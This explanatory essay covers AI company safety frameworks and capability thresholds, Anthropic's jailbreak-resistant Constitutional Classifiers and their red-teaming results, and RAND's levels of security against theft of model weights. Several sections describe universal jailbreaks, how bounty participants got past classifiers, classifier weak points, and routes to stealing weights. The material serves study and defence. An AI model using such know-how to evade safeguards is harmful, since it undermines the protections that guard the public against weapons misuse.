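# How capability levels in AI safety frameworks shape safety research

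## Safety frameworks, capability levels and if-then commitments

A safety framework is a published policy in which an AI company ties its precautions to what its models can do. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. All three rely on capability levels, also called thresholds. A capability level is a defined degree of dangerous ability, such as being able to coach an untrained person through making a biological weapon. In an if-then commitment, the company promises that if a model reaches a given level, it will put certain safeguards in place and hold the model back until it has done so.

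The idea became public in September 2023. Anthropic's first policy took effect on the 19th, and a week later METR published *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), the general proposal Anthropic had drawn on. METR, a research non-profit then called ARC Evals, tests models for dangerous abilities and had advised Anthropic on its commitments.

Companies write these commitments before the dangerous models exist, and often before the safeguards do. Anthropic (2023) warned in that first policy that its higher levels "may sometimes require research or technical breakthroughs". Defining a capability level therefore also sets a research task, and nobody knows the deadline because the safeguards are needed whenever a model turns out to be capable enough.

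### How a level creates work for researchers

Getting from a worry to a piece of research takes five steps:

1. A threat model, meaning an account of who could do what harm with a model, and how.
2. A capability that a model would need before the threat became real.
3. A test that shows whether a model has the capability or is close to it.
4. A safeguard that would keep the risk low even if the model had it.
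5. A decision, usually to train further or to release, that the company will not take until the safeguard is ready.

Most of the research is on tests and safeguards, but the pressure to do it comes from the decision whether to release the model. If a company would release the model without the required safeguard, its policy gives it little extra reason to finish that safeguard.

### One commitment in full: advice on weapons

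Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) examines each part of one such commitment. He invented the example to leave out the commercial and legal considerations that shape a real corporate policy. Karnofsky had worked with METR on the original idea of if-then commitments. He discloses in the paper that he is married to Anthropic's president and through her has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

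Few people know how to make a chemical or biological weapon, and even fewer also want to. Karnofsky hypothesizes that a remote expert could guide a relative novice through the work by answering questions and looking at photographs of the work in progress. If a model could replace that expert, anyone with access to it could get the same guidance. He notes that experts debate whether even a skilled person could make a biological weapon on a modest budget, and that researchers were still testing the claim about remote advice. He adds that tight controls on materials such as synthetic DNA might stop even a well-advised attacker.

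Karnofsky's tripwire is a model's ability to advise a malicious person, interactively, well enough to give that person a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. His footnotes specify a person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise, and define a substantial chance as, for instance, more than 10 percent. Without such numbers, two honest evaluators could disagree about whether the same model had reached the tripwire. Karnofsky does not specify how much damage counts as catastrophic.

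Testing whether a model has reached the tripwire is harder than defining it. The ideal experiment, which nobody can run, would recruit people of this kind, give some of them the model, and count how many succeeded in building the weapon. A laboratory study could approximate this with tasks of similar difficulty that use a harmless organism. Researchers could also have a human expert play the model's part over a chat channel, see where the novices most need help, and turn the transcripts into questions for real models. The most common method in 2024 was to ask models sets of questions about chemistry and biology, which was much cheaper. Answering these questions is easier than building the weapon, so a poor score is some evidence that a model is below the tripwire, but a good score is little evidence that it has reached it.

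Any test can also underestimate a model that would do better with cleverer prompting or extra training, or overestimate one that has memorised the answers. Testers therefore have to work hard to draw out a model's best performance. For these reasons Karnofsky suggests a buffer, with the company acting once tests show that a model is close to the tripwire.

Under the "then" half of his commitment, the company may release the model only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to get the advice out of it. It may also store the model only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who copies the weights can cheaply undo the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests, so even perfect refusals would give little protection without good security. To test the refusals, a company can hire a red team,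 a group that tries to get past them, and accept them only if the group fails. For security, both Anthropic and Google DeepMind drew on guidelines from RAND, a research institute, that match levels of protection to types of attacker.

In September 2024 nobody knew how to deliver the first of these safeguards. Users could get past refusals on nearly any subject with jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to give help its developers trained it to refuse. Karnofsky called reliable refusal an open problem and said there was no guarantee of solving it by any particular date. Developers might instead remove the dangerous knowledge from the training data, but they would struggle to find all of it, might damage the model's general knowledge of biology, and would have to repeat an expensive training run each time they found they had missed something.

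Under Karnofsky's commitment, a developer that cannot supply both safeguards must not release the model or even store it. In practice, the developer would have to pause development at the first warning signs, before the model exists. Karnofsky does not claim that this is always worthwhile, since that depends on the weapons in question and on how much the safeguards cost.

### The three companies' schemes

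| Company and framework | First published | Levels | Consequence of reaching a level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | 19 September 2023 | AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 and ASL-3 defined at the start, ASL-4 and above left for later | Stronger security before further training; stronger protection against misuse before use |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | 18 December 2023, as a beta | Low, Medium, High and Critical; since April 2025 only High and Critical | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development as well |
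| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | 2024, by September | Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), such as "Bio amateur enablement level 1" | Security and deployment measures, chosen case by case in the first version |

Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for handling dangerous organisms. An ASL is strictly a set of safeguards, but people also speak of "an ASL-3 model". A model needed ASL-3 safeguards if it would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. ASL-3 security had to make theft of the weights unlikely for attackers without a state behind them, and expensive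 for states. The model could be released only if leading experts had spent dozens of hours per subject trying to get seriously dangerous help from it and failed.

Anthropic deliberately stopped at ASL-3 because nobody had seen an ASL-4 model, whereas biologists can study the organisms at the top of the biosafety scale. It promised to define ASL-4 before it trained any model that reached ASL-3.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), staff would grade a model twice in each risk category, once without safeguards and once with them. OpenAI would release only models that scored Medium or lower with safeguards on, and go on developing only those that scored High or lower. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped the two lower grades, which had played no part in the company's decisions, and revised which risks it tracked. High now meant that a model significantly increased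 the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical meant that it opened a new route with no ready precedent. The framework named no safeguards for Critical, so it didn't tell researchers what to build. OpenAI wrote that it would halt further development at that level until it had specified some.

Google DeepMind's first version was looser still, as Karnofsky describes it. It listed capability levels and graded security and deployment measures, but didn't specify which measures each level required. The company said it would work that out later. For research, this matters more than the difference in vocabulary, because Anthropic's security staff knew from September 2023 what kind of thief they had to keep out, while Google DeepMind had yet to choose from a range of options.

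The companies have kept rewriting their frameworks since the first versions described above. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect in April 2026.

### What the idea was for

METR wanted a policy acceptable both to people who thought AI extremely dangerous and to people who thought the worry premature. The first group would get limits on development that took effect if tests showed danger, and the second would have to accept little more than the tests. In METR's view, a good policy had to cover the limits beyond which scaling would be unsafe, the protections needed, the evaluations, the response if protections fell behind, and a way for outsiders to check compliance. METR also expected that writing such policies would show developers which protections to put first and give governments something to copy. It did not think voluntary promises would be enough. A month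 after publication, it reworded the opening to say so more plainly, because readers had worried that it was offering these policies as a substitute for regulation.

In his Carnegie paper, Karnofsky named two main benefits of if-then commitments. Companies could test a framework that regulators might later adopt and build agreement around it. Developers could also plan which safeguards had to be ready by when, and staff their teams to match. He thought people could back such commitments without first agreeing on whether the dangers were close.

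When Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of its RSP, it described four ways the policy had been meant to work. First, the RSP was to be an internal forcing function, meaning that it would make the company do work by a certain point because falling short would be damaging or embarrassing. Second, it was to start a "race to the top", in which rivals adopted similar policies. Third, reaching a threshold was to produce evidence that would persuade other companies and governments to act. Fourth, governments were to be ready to help by the time the most demanding levels arrived, because Anthropic suspected that no company could meet their requirements alone. Anthropic judged that the forcing function had worked for ASL-3, but that thresholds had done little to create agreement about risk and that it had to restructure the policy before reaching the higher levels.

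The forcing function is the part of these frameworks that affects research most directly. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave an early description of it in a speech to governments at Britain's AI Safety Summit. In *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (Amodei, 2023), he advised other companies to turn the commitments into product and research requirements, so that a team that missed a deadline would hold up training and product launches. He said that Anthropic's security, trust and safety, red-teaming and interpretability teams (the last study what goes on inside a model) had all had to hire faster to have a reasonable chance of being ready for ASL-3. Amodei was promoting his own policy and gave no headcounts, but he described a plausible mechanism, which gives product teams a stake in whether safety teams meet their deadlines.

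Karnofsky acknowledged that people can only write if-then commitments about dangers someone has already thought of, and that the risks getting attention now may not be the important ones. He also thought the format suited sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents. His partial answer was that different threats often need the same safeguard. Good security for model weights, for example, helps against bioterrorists, hostile governments and probably dangers no one has identified yet. This answer is reasonable for security but weaker for safeguards built around a single subject, such as a filter for questions about pathogens.

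### Why the research has to come first, and the early exits

Amodei told the summit that general progress is predictable because it follows the growth of computing power, but the arrival of any specific skill is not. He compared this to a car industry in which any new model might have a dangerous power nobody had designed. He also said that ASL-3 would need research breakthroughs, because a released model must never give out the dangerous information, even to expert red-teamers. If he is right on both points, a company that waits until a model reaches the level before starting the research will almost certainly be late. OpenAI likewise said that many of its measures for High and Critical risk, including tighter security, "require adequate lead time to implement". It planned to forecast dangerous capabilities and keep an internal "preparedness roadmap".

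Anthropic planned to test a model each time its effective compute (training computation, adjusted for better methods) grew fourfold. To leave time for safeguards, it planned to set the tests to trigger about a sixfold increase before the model became dangerous. Amodei estimated that available computation was growing eightfold a year. At that pace, a sixfold margin lasts about ten months, but only about ten weeks would remain if the model had fallen just short of the trigger at the previous test. Better training methods would shorten both periods. Ten weeks may be enough to turn on an existing safeguard, but it is hardly enough to invent one. Anthropic therefore promised to stop training until the required security was ready, and to manage its finances so that it could sustain a pause.

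The early frameworks also included exceptions. METR recommended one for cases where cautious companies slow down and reckless ones do not. A developer could continue scaling if it thought the risk from others was unacceptably high and had exhausted the alternatives, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic's 2023 exception was narrower. Anthropic envisaged loosening its rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and only in consultation with governments. A rival company's dangerous model would not justify loosening them, since Anthropic did not count other companies' language models when it measured how much risk its own would add.

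OpenAI adopted a more permissive policy in 2025, allowing itself to lower its own requirements if another developer released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It would have to say so publicly, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer. This exception weakens the incentive to do safety research, because a competitor's carelessness can make an unfinished safeguard acceptable. METR argued that a company would still want the safeguard, if only to avoid announcing that it was going ahead with something dangerous.

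### Four kinds of work, four questions

Companies have attached several kinds of work to their capability levels. Capability tests show when a model is close to a level. Security work protects model weights from theft. Misuse safeguards stop users from getting dangerous help. They include refusals, classifiers (separate, smaller models that check inputs and outputs), monitoring, and limiting access to vetted users. Anthropic's 2023 policy suggested fixing a newly found jailbreak within half the time in which it could realistically lead to catastrophe.

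Assurance, meaning evidence and argument that a model is safe, is the least developed area. It includes safety against misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI's 2025 framework lists claims a company might try to support: that the model lacks the ability to cause the harm on its own, that it holds to human values in unfamiliar situations, that it follows instructions, that overseers would catch it misbehaving, or that the surrounding system leaves it without the means to cause the harm. Amodei expected ASL-4 to require an "affirmative case" for safety, based on a detailed understanding of the model's inner workings. Security engineers can draw on established practice, but Anthropic said in 2023 that the evidence for an affirmative case was generally not possible to produce.

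To see how a given capability level affected research, we can ask what the company required at that level, what research followed, whether the safeguard was ready when a model reached the level, and whether the research would have happened anyway.

Lead time, the time between a safeguard being ready and a model reaching the level that requires it, gives a common measure for the third question. If a company finishes a classifier in March and a model reaches the level in September, the lead time is six months. If the model reaches the level in March and the classifier is finished in September, the lead time is minus six months, and the company has either paused, used an exit or broken its commitment. The date a model reaches a level can be uncertain. Anthropic found that its models had clearly approached some thresholds but was unsure whether they had passed them, so the date given is often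 when the company decided to act as if the model had reached the level.

There is no measure for the fourth question, and the answer probably varies with the kind of work. Anthropic already treated its weights as core intellectual property before it wrote any levels, so it had commercial reasons to guard them, and the levels explain only part of any improvement in security. Companies also have commercial reasons to prevent jailbreaks that would embarrass them in public. They have less commercial reason to write an argument that a model is not misaligned, because few customers are asking for one.

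## The biological weapons level and jailbreak-resistant classifiers

Biological weapons are the clearest case of a capability level leading to safety research. In September 2023, Anthropic promised to equip a future model with a safeguard that nobody yet knew how to build. Twenty months later, it released Claude Opus 4 with a working version of that safeguard.

### What the ASL-3 deployment standard required

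ASL-3 applies to models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic also has to apply it when it cannot yet show that a model is well below that level of capability. The deployment half of ASL-3 deals with people who have ordinary access and want help with a weapon.

The deployment standard became more detailed and somewhat softer. Anthropic promised in 2023 to release the model only if leading experts failed to get dangerous help from it. By May 2025 the policy called for safeguards that made the company "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model, and it listed seven criteria. The table summarises the criteria from Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) and a companion document, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

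| Criterion | What Anthropic had to show | What it relied on in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | It had mapped the ways someone could misuse the model catastrophically | Advice from biosecurity experts, including the consultancy Deloitte and the non-profit SecureBio |
| Defence in depth | Several layers, each catching what got past the one before | Refusal training, real-time classifiers, monitoring after the event |
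| Red-teaming | Attackers with realistic resources were highly unlikely to get seriously useful help consistently | Internal and outside testers, and a bug bounty (payment for reported flaws) |
| Rapid remediation | It would find and fix jailbreaks before they meaningfully raised the risk | Retraining the classifiers on variations of each new jailbreak |
| Monitoring | It had settled in advance what evidence would show the safeguards working | Slower and stronger classifiers, the bounty, and firms that watch black markets |
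| Trusted users | Customers with a less restricted model were under equivalent controls | Manual vetting and continued monitoring |
| Third-party environments | The same protection applied where partners host the model | The same classifiers and access rules on every platform |

The red-teaming criterion now concerned attackers with realistic resources, whereas the 2023 promise had concerned the best experts available. In defining "robust" for its safeguards report, Anthropic rejected a numerical target because nobody can yet reliably estimate the chance of an AI-assisted attack. It chose instead to identify the most likely ways a model could help someone get and use such a weapon, and to put significant obstacles in the way. It acknowledged that a stricter reader could demand protection against every path, or safeguards that never fail. Anthropic's reading is defensible, since a policy that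 asks for quick repairs must expect some breaches. But the company wrote the standard, interpreted it, and judged that it had met it.

The experts thought the most likely danger was a non-expert who needs dozens of answers over weeks or months. Such a person would gain little from a single leaked answer but a lot from a universal jailbreak, which is one prompting method that gets detailed and correct answers to nearly every question in a subject. Anthropic therefore focused on universal jailbreaks and did not try to stop people from extracting single facts that are already easy to find.

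Ordinary refusal training could not do this, since in 2025 an internet search still turned up effective universal jailbreaks for most companies' models. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, found that the training helped little against people trying to get round it. On a sample of prompts from a red-teaming exercise, a model with no refusal training gave harmful answers to about 16 percent, and a model with refusal training to about 14 percent. Both figures are low, probably because the red-teamers had reworded many of their prompts until little harmful was left in them. The researchers also tested automated jailbreaks, keeping only those that worked on an unrestricted model, and 86 percent of these got past refusal training.

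### How the classifiers work

Constitutional Classifiers are named after the constitution, a set of plain-English rules that the researchers write first to define which subjects are permitted and which are forbidden. The paper's example, on chemical weapons, permits explanations of high-school chemistry and lists of common medicines, and forbids help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. Without a list of permitted subjects, a filter blocks too many harmless questions.

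To train the classifiers, the researchers prompt a "helpful-only" model, which has had no refusal training, to write questions that cover every category in the constitution, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes accidental refusals. The researchers create more examples by translating them, rewording them and applying known jailbreak styles, and they also use a model to generate new attacks. Finally, they add a large pool of harmless text so that the training data includes plenty of normal use.

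They train two classifiers on this material. The input classifier scores the user's whole request. After each token (a word or piece of a word) the main model produces, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer once that estimate passes a threshold. This way, users with harmless questions still see text appear as it is written.

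To learn to judge a whole answer from its opening words, the classifier is trained on examples that each have a single label *y*, harmful or harmless, for the entire text. At every position, the training procedure penalises the gap between *y* and *p(t)*, the classifier's estimate after *t* tokens. The total loss is the sum of these penalties plus a term that preserves the classifier's general skill with language. Over the first three-quarters of training, the researchers gradually replace *p(t)* with the highest estimate so far in the text. This matches real use, where one high score ends the answer.

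To cover a new subject, the researchers rewrite the constitution and generate new data. Reusing the method this way partly answers the worry that a filter for one subject is useless against other dangers, though each filter is still narrow.

### What the first tests found

Sharma and colleagues tested two systems, and neither achieved both of the results that people quote from the paper. The first was a prototype built for strength, with classifiers made from Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarding that same model. Through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, the researchers invited 405 people to break it, and about 183 actively took part. Participants tried to get answers to ten CBRN questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90 percent confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), but this may be too high because the researchers calibrated the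 estimate on participants' own reports.

None of the 113 reports that participants submitted answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unrestricted model, though nine answered more than six questions at that standard. When the researchers required detail similar to an unrestricted model's, the best participant answered six questions across all their reports. But the prototype refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service, so the company could not have sold it.

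The second system, unlike the first, was practical to run. Its classifiers came from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, and their constitution covered only chemical weapons. Fewer than 5 percent of automated jailbreak attempts succeeded against it, compared with 86 percent without classifiers. It raised refusals on a sample of 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points, although the increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry, and it added 23.7 percent to the computation needed to run the model. As of January 2025, it had been tested only against automated attacks, not by human red-teamers.

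Sharma and colleagues also tried to estimate real-world risk from the human results. They modelled a weapons project as a chain of independent steps and gave the attacker a 60 percent chance of a detailed answer at each. If only detailed answers helped, the attacker would get through ten steps less than 1 percent of the time. The researchers offer the model as an illustration. Real steps differ in difficulty, a partial answer may be enough for some of them, and an attacker can try again.

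### From policy to release in twenty months

Anthropic published its first RSP in September 2023. In October 2024, it published a plan for its ASL-3 safeguards that already included vetted access, real-time classifiers on prompts and answers, slower monitoring afterwards, and rapid repair of jailbreaks. The classifier paper followed in January 2025. Anthropic turned on the ASL-3 protections on 22 May 2025, as Crouse reported in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (2025).

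Anthropic never established that Claude Opus 4 had reached the level. It had judged the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to be far enough below it. After releasing that model, Anthropic decided to put the stronger protections on its next frontier model whether or not tests showed a need, partly to prepare early and partly to learn from real use. Opus 4 then did clearly better on weapons-related tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from anything they had tried before. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model had reached the level, and nine months later it still described the evidence as ambiguous.

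The lead time is therefore short, and its exact length depends on when the safeguard counts as ready. About four months passed between the research paper and the release of Opus 4. A deployable version came later than the paper, and little time before the release, since Anthropic ran a bug bounty on its ASL-3 classifiers shortly before the launch, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the guarded model. If Opus 4 was really below the threshold, the lead time is longer than both estimates. In any case, the safeguard came before the release, and Anthropic did not have to pause or use an exception.

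The standard lists four kinds of weapon, but at launch Opus 4's classifiers covered only biological weapons, and Anthropic was still considering whether to extend them.

### The case Anthropic made for its safeguards

Anthropic's policy also required it to document why it thought the safeguards were good enough. Much of the evidence in the resulting report comes from a public challenge to jailbreak an earlier version of the classifiers, using eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four did so on all eight. Those four each needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. On seven of the eight questions, the successful answers scored lower on average than an unrestricted model's. Anthropic attributes much of this gap to participants moving on once they had a passing score, so the gap is weaker evidence than it seems of how much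 jailbreaks degrade a model's answers.

Four outsiders obtained a complete set of answers, which looks like a failed test under the 2023 promise. Anthropic argued for judging the result by the 2025 standard, under which it is evidence that a universal jailbreak now takes a skilled person about a week of work, whereas previously almost anyone could find one online.

Anthropic tested the release candidates mostly with automated tests. The new classifiers blocked 99.7 percent of about 10,000 disguised biology requests. They also blocked 98.3 percent of the attacks that had worked best in earlier red-teaming, compared with 93.1 percent for the older, heavily tested system. Anthropic also tested how quickly it could repair a breach. When it retrained a classifier on the first half of its red-teaming data and on machine-made variations of those attacks, the success rate of attacks in the second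 half fell from 11 percent to 0.53 percent. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes, and checking it took another hour or two. However, the share of harmless graduate-level biology questions that the classifier blocked rose from 17.9 to 21.5 percent. These safeguards hinder biologists most, which is why Anthropic lets vetted customers apply for exemptions.

Based on this, Anthropic predicted that an effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. It offered rewards of up to $26,000 to encourage people to report jailbreaks rather than sell them. It acknowledged that its protection was weaker against attackers who need only a little advice, or who take a route to a weapon that it had not studied. FAR.AI, a safety research non-profit, reportedly found a universal jailbreak in a six-hour test around the time of the launch. The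 launch classifiers covered only biology, so the importance of that finding depends on whether the test did too.

### The work outside the research team

The classifiers were only part of the job, according to Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on the RSP. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the systems that serve customers, keep those systems cheap and fast, and adjust them with every update. Other staff had to handle complaints about blocked questions, decide on exemption requests, and make sure that partners hosting the models applied the same rules. These people reported to different managers and disagreed about how dangerous the models were, and many had more urgent things to do.

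Karnofsky thinks the policy mattered most here. Everyone knew that the company had publicly committed to robustness against jailbreaks, and a senior official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, followed the decisions that could weaken it. Writing the safeguards report also helped, because the people who wrote it had to collect information from across the company and so learned where the defences were weakest. Afterwards, when someone proposed loosening a safeguard, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in the next version. Anthropic later treated the report as a prototype for the Risk Reports it now publishes regularly.

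Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have reached this level of robustness without something very like the RSP, but he is quite uncertain whether the goal deserved all the effort it received. He suggests that high robustness on a few subjects may be worth less than moderate robustness on many, and he does not consider AI helping novices make weapons the gravest danger from the technology. His account is limited as evidence because he helped to invent these policies and works for Anthropic. His doubt is more credible because it runs against his own interest. It also concerns a real tradeoff, since the people who spent 2024 and 2025 on this problem could have worked on another one.

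### The second generation

The classifiers kept improving after the level took effect. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) set out to fix weaknesses found in further testing and to reduce the computing power the classifiers required.

They replaced the separate input and output checks with an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the request that produced it. They then split the work into two stages. The first uses little compute and checks all traffic, passing only suspicious exchanges to the second, which uses more. Because the first stage only passes exchanges to the second, it can be oversensitive without annoying users.

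The last change was to use a linear probe as the low-compute check. A language model produces long lists of internal numbers, called activations, for each token it processes. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a harm score. Because the model has already computed the activations, the probe adds almost no computation. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues using Google's open Gemma models, a probe needs about 377,000 calculations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

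Training the probe raised a problem that also affects the output classifier. Many harmful answers start harmlessly, so if a training example has only one label for the whole text, the probe learns to flag harmless openings. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weighted each position's contribution to the training penalty in proportion to the exponential of the probe's harm score there. Positions that the probe scores as harmless then barely count towards the penalty, while a confident false alarm in a harmless text counts heavily. The probe also makes different mistakes from a separate classifier, and averaging their scores gave better results than using either alone.

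The researchers tested four systems in a similar red-teaming exercise with eight CBRN questions. They classed a jailbreak as high-risk if it produced answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model's answers.

| System | Computing cost (separate checks = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks found | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output checks | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
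| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The compute savings are large and well supported. The researchers measured refusals for the last system by running it silently on Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic throughout December 2025, and the probe passed only about 5.5 percent of that traffic to the second stage. The improvement in refusals is smaller than the paper's headline suggests. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05 percent refusal rate with the 0.38 percent in the 2025 paper, but the older design already had a rate of 0.073 percent in their own comparison.

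The evidence on robustness is more limited. Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk jailbreak, which took 30 hours, and none that worked on all eight questions. One jailbreak is very little to base a comparison on. At the rate for separate checks, 198,000 attempts would produce three or four high-risk jailbreaks on average, but one or none about 12 percent of the time. The questions and rewards changed between exercises, which makes the comparison even less reliable. Cunningham and colleagues also disclose that experts outside the bounty programme, using substantial effort and automated tools, found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system without the probe.

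Cunningham and colleagues also measured how much the jailbreaks damaged the model's performance. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74 percent of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly, but only 32 and 49 percent under two attacks that had beaten the older classifiers. An attacker who gets through may therefore get much less accurate answers. The researchers don't find this very reassuring, because the gap between the two attacks suggests that someone could find one that does less damage.

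Anthropic has kept the overall design, and one of its 2026 Risk Reports lists real-time classifiers, offline monitoring, access controls, a bug bounty, threat intelligence and rapid response as its protections against misuse for models under ASL-3. The company's newer research goals include developing automated red-teaming that outperforms the hundreds of people in the bounty programme.

### Would it have happened anyway?

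There is good evidence that the level shaped this research inside Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues state in their first footnote that they did the work as part of the company's RSP commitments, and Karnofsky says researchers prioritized it largely because the policy created pressure for it. A company that only wanted to avoid embarrassing headlines would also have had little reason to develop a filter that at first refused almost half of its traffic, or to accept computing costs nearly a quarter higher in the first practical version.

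OpenAI built filters too. Cunningham and colleagues describe a two-tier system that it documented in 2025, in which a fast classifier checks whether a conversation is about biology and a second one, which uses more compute, examines those that are. The first stage of their own system looks for jailbreak attempts instead of a topic, but the two designs are similar. OpenAI's system is weak evidence of what companies would do without capability levels, because OpenAI had its own High level to meet. It does suggest that a level can lead to this kind of work at more than one company.

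Google DeepMind's researchers had a vaguer target, but the most informative comparison would be with companies whose frameworks require even less or that have no framework. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that "some companies" had built classifiers against biological weapons similar to its own. It gave no names or dates, but "some" suggests that other companies had not. Commercial pressure would have affected all of them, so it probably doesn't explain the difference by itself.

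Content filters are an old idea, and AI companies would probably have eventually used one to block help with biological weapons. The policy more likely made the filter stronger and brought it into use sooner. Anthropic had tested its design against thousands of hours of paid attacks, and had an organisation ready to run it, before it was sure that any of its models needed the protection.

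## The security standard for model weights and the insider exemption

Anthropic's classifiers run on computers that Anthropic or its hosting partners control. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model on other computers, where no classifier blocks its answers, nobody monitors the conversations and Anthropic has no account to close. They can also undo the refusal training and spend unlimited time on the long series of conversations that Anthropic expects a weapon-maker to need.

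Theft is also permanent. Anthropic aims to strengthen its classifiers against a newly found jailbreak within days or weeks, but it can't recall a copied file. Running a stolen model is cheap compared with training one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and an estimated running cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A thief would need the model's architecture, the plan for how the weights fit together, but might be able to infer it from the weights. RAND counted one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

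### RAND's five levels

In 2024, RAND observed that companies' safety frameworks often defined their levels by the attackers a model should be secured against, without concrete plans for doing so. RAND tried to supply those plans. It interviewed about thirty experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff to a military takeover. The experts scored how feasible each attack was for five classes of attacker. RAND then placed each defence at the lowest level where the attack it counters becomes feasible, and made adjustments after further discussion.

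| Level | Attackers the system should withstand | Some of the measures the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Access controls, multifactor login, commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, and insiders such as disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard, approval by several people, two independent layers of security |
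| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. RAND presents them as a guide for security teams, not a standard to certify against. The lower levels are more reliable, because the experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and argued about details at SL3. They disagreed about basic matters at the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

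RAND wrote that achieving SL5 "is currently not possible". AI companies have to keep their models online to serve customers, and RAND didn't think existing products and ordinary good practice could protect any internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Some of the necessary equipment did not exist. RAND recommended developing devices that hold the weights and allow only the operations a language model needs. It expected companies to need help from national security agencies and thought some of the work could take years. These difficulties became pressing for Anthropic when it had to plan for ASL-4, which it expected, according to its policy, to cover theft by states.

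RAND also identified confidential computing as a nearer-term research target. This technique uses special hardware to protect data while a processor is working on it, so that someone who controls the rest of the machine still can't read it. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that it would be a major improvement and was feasible soon, though it was not ready for production use in mid-2024.

### What ASL-3 security required

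The ASL-3 security standard required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". These attackers included politically motivated hackers, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, Anthropic's own employees, and state-sponsored hackers using broad techniques not aimed specifically at Anthropic.

The standard left out state programmes that specifically target the company and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can build new attacks from zero-days (software flaws the maker doesn't yet know about). Anthropic reasoned that a model at this level would not meaningfully increase such groups' ability to do harm. This fits a threshold based on helping people with basic scientific training, since a state that can already make biological weapons gains little from beginner's advice.

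To show it met the standard, Anthropic had to map the likely attacks, apply recognised security frameworks, plan audits, and make sure partners hosting its models had equivalent controls. In the standard, Anthropic also expected that 5 to 10 percent of employees would work on security.

The same standard applied at a second capability level, which covers models that can fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. In May 2025 the company had not found that any model had reached it, but the dispute over insiders is partly about this level.

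Anthropic's security team had an earlier deadline than its classifier team because thieves can steal a model's weights as soon as they exist, while a classifier has to work only when the public gets access. Version 2.2 of the policy therefore covered storing a model as well as deploying it. If Anthropic could not put the required security in place immediately, it had to act promptly to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime.

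### What Anthropic built

Anthropic published a list of planned security controls in October 2024 and said that many were already in place. The list included tools that let researchers work without directly accessing the weights, and sweeps of its offices for surveillance devices. Security staff would also plant fake model weights as bait, so that any attempt to open them would reveal an intrusion.

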